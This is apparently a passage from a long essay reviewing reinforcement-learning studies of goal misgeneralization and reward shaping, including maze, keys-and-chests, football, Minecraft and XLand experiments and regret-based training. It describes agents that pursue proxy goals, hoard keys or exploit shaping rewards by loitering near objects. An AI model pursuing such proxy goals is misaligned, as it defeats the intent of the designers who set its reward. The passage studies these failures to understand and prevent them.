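In the second version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This experiment shows which object the agent wanted, but not whether it wanted to be near the object, have it, or make it exist, because touching the object ended the episode.

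Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They found that the game in the original test shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect what the agent could see. They then built a simpler version with pure colours and small mazes, in which both objects stayed visible.

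Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

The explanation is that computers store a picture as red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either of those channels. An agent that relies on the green channel can also detect a green line, while one that relies on the red channel can't, and goes for the yellow gem instead. The apparent preference for colour or shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel, but that choice didn't explain it fully. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between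 the gem and the red line. One agent liked green lines best, then red lines, then yellow gems.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them, though fully competent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So whether a single trained robot stops beside a diamond or picks it up is weak evidence of what its reward tends to teach, because another run with the same reward might end differently.

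### Keys, shields and other means to an end

Keys and Chests bears more directly on possession. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and spends one key on each chest it opens. In training, keys were scarce, so the supply of keys limited its reward. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to gather as many keys as possible and occasionally visit chests.

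Training reinforces actions that lead to reward later, so the agent could learn to collect keys even though picking them up earned no reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a chest worth 1 that the agent opens 30 steps after picking up a key still adds 0.97 to the return at the pick-up. The updates can therefore strengthen key-collecting almost as much as chest-opening. Collecting surplus keys also lowers the return only slightly, since a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of the last chest by about 5%.

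The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures and left the remaining chests closed. It already had these keys, so a desire to have them doesn't explain this behaviour. It may have learned to go to anything that looks like a key, which is closer to wanting to be near keys. Or it may have wanted more keys and mistaken the display for part of the maze.

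Shah and colleagues found a similar result in a game played on a 14 by 14 grid. The agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Picking up shields earned nothing. One group of agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In a test of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

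The agents trained on short episodes had a mixture of goals, as Turner would expect. They collected fewer apples than the agents trained on long episodes, but still collected some. It is again unclear whether they wanted to have shields or to pick them up. One way to find out is to watch what an agent does when it is carrying ten shields, the most the game allows. An agent that wants to have shields then has no reason to go to another, but one that wants to pick them up might still do so.

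Another of Shah and colleagues' agents had to visit five coloured spheres in the right order, earning a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it could often follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that always chose wrongly, the agent followed it too and did far worse than random play, although it could observe its own penalties. The agent may have learned to stay near the bot even though the reward was correct, but it may equally have learned to copy the bot's route. Testing it with a bot that stood still, far from any sphere, would distinguish between these explanations.

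Keys can attract an agent even without training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk through small grids to a goal square. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. These results can't show what a reward teaches, because the researchers only prompted the model. But they support one part of Turner's story, that a network can bring associations between objects and what people do with them into a new task.

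In all these cases the designers left the means unrewarded. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse what happens when the reward function also rewards the means, as shaping rewards often do. In their example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, worth −1, to reach a goal with a large reward, and then takes a long time to return. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and a full round takes 100 steps. If the designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1, staying there yields 1 per step, while completing rounds yields about 0.2 per step. The best policy under that reward is to stay there for ever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Further training would reinforce this choice. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, training on levels with spare keys would discourage hoarding them, because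 the reward is correct there too.

### Trees that had to go on existing

Only one of these games makes the continued existence of an object matter. In Shah and colleagues' tree game, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to leave most of the trees alone. With nine trees left, a new one appears about every 3.5 steps on average. With one left, it takes about 12 steps, and with none, about a million.

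The agent learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement raised its reward, and the forest stayed nearly full. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. A reward for removing trees had taught it to remove them, even though its future reward depended on their existence. Eventually it learned to chop less, and the forest usually had between six and nine trees.

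The agent had probably learned a rule about when to chop, based on the number of trees in view, rather than a desire for the trees to exist. The researchers partly tested this by putting the agent in separate grids where every tree grew back immediately, so that sparing trees achieved nothing. When there were six trees or fewer, the trained agent still chopped no more than an agent moving at random. To show that it wanted the trees to exist, an experiment would have to let it protect them in another way, such as by putting out a fire.

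### When a proxy wins

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization, varied training and a proxy that later stops matching the reward. Nearly any realistic task meets both, so the conditions don't predict which goal an agent will learn. More informatively, the researchers expect agents to favor proxies that are simpler or more often rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about food and love.

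Simplicity could explain the CoinRun result, since moving right takes less computation than finding a coin. Frequency could explain the Keys and Chests result, because the agent comes across keys before it can open any chests. By the same reasoning, a robot should often learn to want to be near diamonds rather than to have them, because it gets near them more often than it holds them.

This reasoning would be more convincing if somebody had measured simplicity beforehand and used it to predict the outcome. In most of these experiments, the researchers saw what the agent did and then described it as simple. The colour tests show how such descriptions can mislead, because "yellow" seems a simpler feature than "diagonal line", but the feature that mattered was a single colour channel. Elliott and colleagues measured complexity, but in networks that had already learned the policies. The experiments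 also don't show how often correct rewards lead to wrong goals, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

### The same object, with only the relation changed

None of these experiments keeps the object the same and varies only whether the agent is rewarded for being near it, having it or making it exist. Langosco and colleagues varied location, colour and the supply of items that help the agent earn reward. In these games, touching the coin, cheese or line ends the episode, and walking over a key or shield picks it up, so an agent that wanted to reach the object would behave the same as one that wanted to have it.

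A direct test would need an object that the agent can approach without taking, a separate action for picking it up, and a machine that makes more of them. Three groups of agents could train in the same rooms, each with a reward for a different relation, and then face the loose diamond and the lever in the test room. The rewards would have to favour the same behaviour but differ in timing or frequency, as they do in practice, or all three groups would get identical training. For example, the reward for nearness could come on arrival and the reward for possession one step later. Some rooms could also be distinguishing levels of the kind that Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training method searches for.

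Because the random seed matters so much, each reward would have to be tested in many training runs. Suppose one reward leads to nearness in 50% of runs and another in 65%. Chance would usually hide the difference with ten runs per reward, but 200 runs per reward would reveal it most of the time. In the small mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, a run takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 600 runs would take about 400 hours, roughly the time needed to train thirteen of Langosco and colleagues' agents.

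## Experiments that change the reward in stages

Designers often reward an agent first for approaching an object and later for something else. A robot arm might earn a reward for reaching towards an object, then for grasping it, lifting it and putting it where it belongs. If the early reward has a lasting effect, the trained robot may still want to be near the object, even though its later rewards were for having or using it.

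The minimal network from the diamond debate shows how such a pull could last. After training on approach, its nearness weight was 3.2. Suppose the designer now rewards only picking the diamond up. The robot is near the diamond whether or not it picks it up, so practice strengthens the possession weight and leaves the nearness weight unchanged. Walking to the diamond still leads to reward, so it doesn't weaken the nearness weight either. The robot would then approach a diamond bolted to the floor 96% of the time, even if it recognized that the diamond couldn't be taken. The nearness weight would fall only if training included bolted diamonds and the robot wasted time on them.

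A robot rewarded only for possession from the start would also learn to value nearness somewhat, because it has to walk to a diamond to take it. An experiment on lasting effects would therefore have to compare this robot with one trained on staged rewards, in a room where the diamond is bolted down. Most studies of staged rewards instead measured how often the agent completed its task.

### Why a later stage has to earn more

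Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm earned a reward at every step, and the reward was larger in later stages. Suppose an arm earns a per step in one stage and b per step in the next, and needs m steps without reward to get from one to the other. If there is no time limit, it does better to move on when

γᵐb > a

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps between stages, b has to be about 11% larger than a. It has to be much larger near the end of an episode. With twelve steps left, the arm would earn a twelve times if it stayed but b only twice if it moved on, so b would have to be more than six times a, ignoring discounting. If the last stage ends the episode with a single reward, that reward has to be larger still. With discounting, holding a brick forever at 0.25 per step is worth 25, so a single reward ten steps away would have to exceed 27.6.

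Designers can avoid this problem by rewarding changes instead of states. Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, did so for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their reward has three stages:

| Stage | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Reach | 0.3 × the decrease in the gripper's distance to the object |
| Place | 0.3 × the decrease in the object's distance to its destination |
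| Leave | 0.3 × the increase in the gripper's distance to the object |

They express each distance as a fraction of its starting value, so a completed stage earns about 0.3 before discounting, whatever the route. Standing still earns nothing. If the gripper moves a tenth of the way forward and then back forever, it earns about 0.015 in total at their discount factor of 0.99. The same motion would earn about 1.5 with a plain approach bonus, which doesn't penalize the backward moves.

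The Leave stage matters most for the learned goal. Once the object is in place, an arm that keeps holding it or stays near it loses up to 0.3 in reward, so every completed episode gives a training signal against both goals. The stage also creates a risk that the arm will retreat and return repeatedly, earning about 0.6 per round trip, if it can switch back to the Reach stage after leaving. Preventing this depends on the rules in Pan and colleagues' software, which determine the current stage from the gripper and the object's position, give Leave priority over Place once the arm has released the object, and prevent rapid switching.

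### Better results in unfamiliar scenes

Pan and colleagues tested their model with changed camera angles and starting positions:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 81.0% |
| With added spatial information, no reinforcement learning | 83.25% |
| The same, trained with a reward for success only | 77.5% |
| The same, trained with the staged reward as well | 83.0% |

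Also changing how the model explored raised the last figure to 83.75%. Pan and colleagues conclude that dense rewards, which arrive at most steps, make training more robust than a reward for success alone. Their results support this, but the staged reward only avoided the damage done by training on success alone, leaving the model about as good as it had been before reinforcement learning. They used two random seeds and about 400 test episodes per seed, so chance could easily move each figure by a couple of points.

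In the illustrated failures, the arm misses the object or its destination when the view changes. An arm that reaches for a cup and misses has lost skill, but its goal may be unchanged. The staged reward therefore seems to have helped the model keep its ability to find things. Nobody tested whether the arm would stay beside an object if leaving no longer earned any reward.

### Distance rewards that taught an arm to leave the box alone

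In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found that rewards based on distance can prevent learning altogether. They trained a simulated arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so it slid to a target out of reach, and to pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. Their ordinary reward was −1 at each step until the object was close enough to the target, then 0.

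With that reward alone, the arm learned none of the tasks. When the box ends up in the wrong place, hindsight experience replay also trains the agent on the attempt as if that place had been the target, which turns a failure into an example of success. With this method, the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

The researchers then replaced the success reward with

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

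where g is the target's position, s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and p sets the power of the distance. With λ = 0, the arm is penalized at each step for the distance that remains. With λ = 1, it is rewarded for reducing the distance. It failed at all three tasks with every version they tried, with or without hindsight replay.

The two settings are more alike than they look. If d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on are the successive distances (raised to the power p), the return over an endless run with λ = 1 is

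(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + …)

The last bracket is the total penalty with λ = 0. At the study's discount factor of 0.98, rewarding progress therefore ranks policies exactly as penalizing distance does, but the differences between policies are a fiftieth as large. The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here either, because these rewards replaced the task reward instead of being added to it.

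Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. One is that a distance reward doesn't measure success, which depends on where the object is at the end of the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and the box must finish within 7 cm of the target. An arm that keeps the box 8 cm away throughout fails, and its distances add up to 400 cm. An arm that leaves the box 30 cm away for half the episode and then holds it 5 cm away succeeds, but its distances add up to 875 cm, so the first arm gets the higher distance reward.

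Their other reason is that distance rewards penalize clumsy practice. If an unskilled push moves the box 1 cm closer 40% of the time and 1 cm further away 60% of the time, pushing moves it 0.2 cm further away on average, so the arm does better by leaving the box alone. In some runs, the arm did learn not to touch the box. Under the success reward, a bad push is penalized no more than doing nothing, so the arm can keep practising.

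The reward was based on the distance between the object and its target, so these arms weren't rewarded for being near the object. The researchers also added a term that rewarded the gripper for approaching the object, but training still failed. Popov and colleagues did teach an arm to stack bricks with more elaborate rewards, so this failure doesn't show that distance rewards never work. If an arm avoids a box because its pushes go wrong, it isn't clear that the arm has learned a goal.

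### Distance first or success first

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, compared switching from sparse to dense rewards with switching from dense to sparse. Agents had to reach a goal position. The sparse reward came only at the goal, and the dense reward added potential-based shaping for getting closer. Some agents had one kind of reward throughout, and others switched after roughly one, two or three twelfths of training. The idea came partly from Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that first explored a maze without rewards later did better than rats rewarded from the start.

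The table gives the study's performance scores, with the best of the three switching times for each order:

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a point | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
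| Cluttered playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

In the cross-shaped maze, agents trained on two of the goals and encountered the third only in evaluation. Starting with the sparse reward gave the best score for every goal, and it also helped in another maze when the walls had unfamiliar textures. This is good evidence that dense rewards can improve generalization if they come after free exploration. Taking the best of three switching times slightly inflates the scores for both mixed orders, but on the arm the difference is too large for that to matter.

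Park and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch is within the first quarter to third of training. Their tests support a weaker claim, because the arm and the playroom agent did best with the latest switch in the comparison, and an even later one might have been better. Earlier switches worked better on other tasks, and the earliest was best for goal 2.

They attribute the poor results of the dense-to-sparse order to a bias left over from the dense phase, which limited how far agents could adapt. The arm's results have a simpler explanation than a lasting pull towards nearness. Agents trained with only sparse rewards also scored zero, so the task was too hard to learn from success alone. An arm that lost the dense reward after at most a quarter of training may not have reached the goal often enough to keep learning.

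Removing a potential can also push an agent away from the object for a while. A critic trained with the distance potential learns the true return plus the distance to the diamond. Suppose reaching the diamond earns 1, γ = 0.9 and the robot is two squares away. The critic's estimate is 1 + 1 = 2 one square away and 0.81 + 3 = 3.81 three squares away. The shaping reward offsets this difference while it continues. Once the designer removes it, the next update values a step toward the diamond at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a step away at 0.9 × 3.81 = 3.43, so the robot learns to retreat. If it still reaches the diamond often enough, the task reward eventually corrects the estimates.

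Training without shaping first and then adding it exaggerates the advantage of approaching. A critic trained without shaping estimates 1 and 0.81 for the same two squares, so when shaping begins, a step forward is worth 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 and a step back about 0.03. The order of the rewards can therefore affect learning even if the agent keeps no habits from the first phase. A designer could prevent this by adding the potential to the critic's estimates when shaping stops and subtracting it when shaping starts. Park and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Both of their rewards were for reaching a place, so their results can't show whether an agent would still want to be near an object once it was rewarded for having it.

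### Chasing the ball

Simulated football provides better evidence on that question, because a player has to reach the ball before it can use it well. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 32 players for two-against-two matches. The players received rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding. They also received shaping rewards for their own speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Running away from the ball had no penalty, so a player could in principle have kept collecting the reward for speed towards the ball by running back and forth.

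The researchers let the reward weights evolve. They periodically compared a player with a randomly chosen rival. If the player's expected win rate was below 47%, they replaced its network and some of its settings, including reward weights, with copies of the rival's. Each setting then had a 10% chance of a random change. Only match results decided which players were copied, so a weight could survive only if players with it won.

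The relative weight on the reward for speed towards the ball fell quickly. Its discount factor also fell, making it a more short-term reward, while the discount factors for goals and for moving the ball towards the goal rose. Early in training, players ran at the ball as fast as they could and crowded around it. Later they chased it less and spread out, and long passes became as common as long interceptions. In a test after 5 billion steps, a player with the ball always dribbled, wherever its teammate was, but after 80 billion steps it looked for a pass.

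The researchers also measured what the players' choices depended on by replacing part of what a player observed with other plausible values. Changing the ball's position had a large effect from early on. Changing the other players' positions had a growing effect after 5 billion steps. The ball still mattered most, but the players were no longer simply running to it.

An early reward for approach evidently doesn't have to leave agents chasing an object forever. But in this experiment, chasing the object made agents lose matches, so training constantly discouraged it. Some of the change may also have come from overwriting a losing player's whole network with a winner's. The result also doesn't show what happens when an old attraction is harmless in training, as it is for a robot that must always walk to a diamond before picking it up.

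Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, kept the reward for approach throughout training in the same game. Their weights make a goal worth far more than anything that leads up to it. In a match of 600 steps, for example, the rewards would be:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Getting closer to the ball | The decrease in distance, as a fraction of the field's diagonal |
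| Reaching the ball for the first time | 6, once |
| Moving the ball up the field, after that | 1.2 × the change in its distances to the two goals |
| Scoring a goal | 60 |
| Each step before a goal | −0.1 |

A player can earn at most 1 for approaching the ball for the first time, and it loses 60 in time penalties, as much as a goal is worth, if it stands beside the ball for the whole match. Staying there therefore doesn't help it maximize this reward.

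The players' speed towards the ball rose early, dropped sharply and then climbed steadily for the rest of training, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment it kept falling after its early peak. The constant approach reward may explain this difference, but so may other differences between the studies. Samtani and colleagues used a different algorithm and about a thousandth as much experience. They also chose each stage's opponents partly by how fast those opponents ran towards the ball, and the new players learned from the opponents' recorded experience. The version of their team that ran at the ball faster also passed more, so running at the ball may simply have been good play.

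Evolving the weights of shaping rewards doesn't always remove their side effects. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), researchers added shaping rewards for coordinated play. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but the ball's average speed towards the goal was about 30% lower. The researchers suggest that the rewards conflicted, and that a population of 16 may have been too small to find good weights for so many rewards.

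*Dribble Master*, by Wang, Zhou and Wu, separated approach and control into two stages of training for a real humanoid robot. In the first stage, the robot learned in simulation to walk and chase a ball that started 10 metres away, with a penalty for its distance from the ball. In the second, the ball started within 2 metres, and the main reward was for making it roll at a commanded speed and direction. After both stages, the robot dribbled the ball to a target in 87% of 15 trials, compared with 33% after training in a single stage. When it had to avoid an obstacle, it succeeded in more than 90% of trials, while the single-stage robot never succeeded.

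Rewarding approach first helped this robot but hurt the agents in Park and colleagues' study. This is likely because those agents then had to learn from success alone, while the dribbling robot got a new dense reward for the next skill. The robot had also learned to walk in the first stage, which it needed for everything else.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the robot still wanted to be near the ball for its own sake. An operator could test this by commanding a ball speed of zero while the ball lay still several metres away. The ball would already satisfy the command, so a robot that cared only about the ball's motion would have no reason to go to it.

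### One reward for each new item

In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where players must first collect and craft a long series of items. Dreamer learns a model of its surroundings and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. In each episode, it earns a reward the first time it gets each of twelve items, including planks, an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond.

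The agent can receive each reward only once, so it gets no extra reward for dropping a log and picking it up again, or for collecting a thousand logs. It also has no reason to stop at an early stage, since only a new item brings more reward.

A one-off reward for getting an item does not teach an agent to keep it. Dreamer needs to keep its iron pickaxe until it has mined a diamond, but it could throw the diamond away immediately without losing any reward. The reward also doesn't always distinguish wanting to have an item from wanting to make one. Planks and pickaxes have to be crafted, so agents with either desire would behave alike. A diamond only has to be found and dug up, so the final reward does not directly support a desire to make more diamonds.

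The published results concern whether Dreamer can get a diamond at all. In an article reprinted in Scientific American (2025), Hafner says Dreamer takes about nine days of continuous play to find at least one. An expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes. No one seems to have tested what Dreamer pursues after it gets a diamond. Researchers could put a second one nearby at that point. An agent that wants diamonds would mine it, while one that has learned to get each item once would have no reason to.

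## Training in situations that tell the relations apart

Agents trained on correct rewards often learned a wrong goal because almost nothing in training penalized it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make most agents seek the coin. A designer could do the same with diamonds by adding rooms where being near a diamond, having it and making it exist call for different actions. But the designer may not know which wrong goal to expect, and the useful rooms may be very rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find such situations automatically, by training the agent mostly where its reward falls furthest short of what it could have earned.

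### Regret and the two theorems

This shortfall, called regret, is the highest expected return that any policy could get in a level minus the expected return of the agent's own policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 for getting hold of a diamond, and a room contains one diamond bolted down close by and a loose one further off. A robot that wants only to be near a diamond stops at the bolted one and earns 0. If the best policy earns 0.9 after discounting, the robot's regret is 0.9. In the training room with the mechanical arm, which hands over any diamond the robot reaches, the same robot has no regret.

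The theorems depend on the size of the loss, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues refine the definition of a distinguishing level. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short by more than C on the true goal. The room with the bolted diamond is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let ε be the allowed shortfall from the best average return, since no real training run reaches the exact optimum. If α is no larger than ε, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and still stays within the allowed shortfall.

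For example, suppose 1% of the training rooms have a bolted diamond, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. The robot that wants nearness does perfectly in the other 99%. Even if it earns nothing in the rooms with bolted diamonds, its average return is only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 below the best possible, so training can stop while it still wants nearness. If 90% of the rooms it meets later have bolted diamonds, and it loses 0.9 in each, its average return will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 below the best possible.

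This theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive training, but not that it will, because it leaves out everything that makes a network more likely to learn one goal than another. For example, a robot might learn to want to have diamonds without ever seeing one that was bolted down.

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. For any policy the agent has, an adversary picks the mix of levels where its regret is highest, and training searches for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Against the robot that wants nearness, the adversary would pick only rooms with bolted diamonds, which raises the robot's average loss from 0.009 to 0.9. Any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on every other mix of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were at the start.

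The proof uses the fact that if the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels. The adversary could have picked the mix that the agent encounters after training, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

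The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the nearer diamond is bolted down in some rooms and loose in others, and the robot can't tell which. Taking it when it is loose earns 1, walking to a loose diamond further off earns 0.8, and the robot has time for only one attempt. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by trying the nearer diamond 20% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.16 in both kinds of room. Because no policy can get the worst case below that, the objective doesn't reward the robot for reducing a regret of 0.16 anywhere else, even in rooms where it can see everything. A refined objective that goes on to reduce regret in the remaining rooms can address this.

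### Three mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. They based the games on Langosco and colleagues' mazes and keys-and-chests game, but could set the share of distinguishing levels from 0 to 100%.

| Game | What earns the reward | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that random training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
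| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | The cheese and dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests | About 10% |

Random training draws new levels from a fixed mix. Mice trained this way pursued the proxy in distinguishing levels unless such levels made up at least roughly the share of the mix shown in the last column. The mice were still skilled, since they did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish even when it was the wrong place to go.

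The researchers compared this with two methods that favour levels with high regret. Prioritized level replay stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between training the agent on stored levels and sampling new ones to estimate the agent's regret in them. ACCEL does the same but also makes a dozen small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the altered versions if they have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never moved cheese out of the corner, but once ACCEL had found one maze with cheese outside the corner, it could fill its store with variations of that maze.

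Both methods worked with far fewer distinguishing levels than random training needed. In the corner game, the mouse learned to seek the cheese under every version of the methods when 1% of the sampled levels placed the cheese outside the corner. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. At that rate, a training run of 200 million steps samples only about 16 distinguishing levels among roughly 1.6 million. When no sampled levels were distinguishing, the methods had none to amplify and the mice misgeneralized, unless the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely.

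Random training improved only a little when run for longer. In the dish game, when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, mice gradually stopped preferring the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerated shortfall ε.

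The dish game is also a rare test of what makes an agent learn a proxy goal. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. When the researchers marked the dish only once, random training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made random training much more likely to produce mice that sought the dish, but they hardly affected the regret-based methods. If agents also tend to learn the more prominent relation, that supports Byrnes's reasoning that a robot should tend to want nearness, because its camera shows nearness at every step.

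Choosing hard levels isn't enough, because some of them are impossible. When the researchers selected levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, the store of training levels for the corner game filled with mazes where walls blocked off the cheese. These made up about 80% of the store under most settings, compared with 18% of the ordinary levels sampled, and the mice failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy could do better, so a method that measures regret correctly discards it.

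But regret is hard to measure outside a small maze, because nobody can calculate the best possible return. A practical method substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training. When chests are scarce, a mouse seldom opens them quickly by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9, but the mouse has never got more than 1.5 and now averages 1.4. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is 0.1, so the method skips a level that would have taught the mouse not to hoard keys.

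The same error would be worse if the reward were for making diamonds. If a robot has never pulled the lever in a room, its best return from production there is zero, and so is its estimated regret. The method would treat the room as one where the robot has nothing to learn.

### When the reward in the rare rooms is wrong

The second theorem guarantees low regret under whatever reward the designer wrote, so the method relies on that reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. A shaping reward makes this assumption harder to satisfy.

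Under the earlier reward that taught a robot to loiter, hovering beside a diamond is worth 10 and picking it up at once is worth 1. A robot that wants to have the diamond has a regret of 9 in any room where it could have hovered. A regret-based method would select those rooms and train the robot to hover, which would remove the goal the designer wanted more thoroughly than training in randomly chosen rooms would.

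Potential-based shaping avoids this, because it changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Regret is the difference between two such returns, so the changes cancel, and an adversary given the exact regret selects the same levels with or without shaping. A designer can therefore use a potential based on nearness to help a robot learn to get an object, and still use regret to find the rooms where the robot has learned to be near the object instead.

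Like the games they are based on, the mazes can't show whether a mouse wanted to reach the cheese or to have it. Comparing the relations requires an environment where they are separate goals.

### Agents that know which relation to pursue

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes goals there as combinations of four relations (being near, holding, seeing and being on) and their opposites. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to be near a yellow pyramid while an opponent is not holding it. The agent's reward is 1 at every step while its goal is true, for up to 900 steps. Its inputs include the goal but not the reward.

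After five generations of training, the best agent earned some reward in every test task that was possible for a human, although none had appeared in training. In 500 tasks with a single relation each, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when it started afresh with the new goal.

So a single network can learn to pursue nearness, possession and other relations, and can switch between them when its instructions change. This suggests that such distinctions are not too subtle for a network to learn from trial and error. But besides rewarding the network, Stooke and colleagues trained it to predict whether each relation in its goal was currently true, which directly taught it the difference between "near" and "hold".

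The results don't show which relation an agent would learn without being told. An XLand agent trains on a huge variety of goals, and what earns the reward changes with its instructions. A diamond robot with a shaped reward has no such instructions and may never meet a situation where one relation holds without the others.

Even the instructed agents may not tell every relation apart. An agent holding the purple sphere is also near it, so picking it up doesn't reduce the agent's reward in a task that rewards nearness. The designer could test whether the agent distinguishes the two by changing the goal to "near the sphere and not holding it", which XLand allows.

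An agent's behaviour can mislead someone trying to infer its goal. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is only to see the other player. The fourth-generation agent stood still once the other player was in view, and often lost sight of them when they moved. The fifth-generation agent followed the other player and stayed right beside them. Someone who didn't know the instructions might conclude that this agent wanted to be near the other player, when staying close was just a good way to keep them in sight.

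XLand also allows a comparison between event and state rewards. In the first two generations, agents earned a reward each time they made their goal true and each time they made it false again. This encouraged them to experiment, and they earned some reward in 91% of test tasks. But their tenth-percentile score, which they exceeded in 90% of tasks, was only 23% of a reference score based on other trained agents. The next three generations earned the ordinary reward for every step on which the goal was true, and the final agent reached 95% and 82% on the same two measures. Agents first trained to bring a relation about evidently learned to maintain it later. The change of reward may not explain all of the improvement, however, because part of it came from further training.

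XLand has no goal about whether an object exists. One of its gadgets can remove an object, but the object returns three seconds later.

### A world where objects can be made

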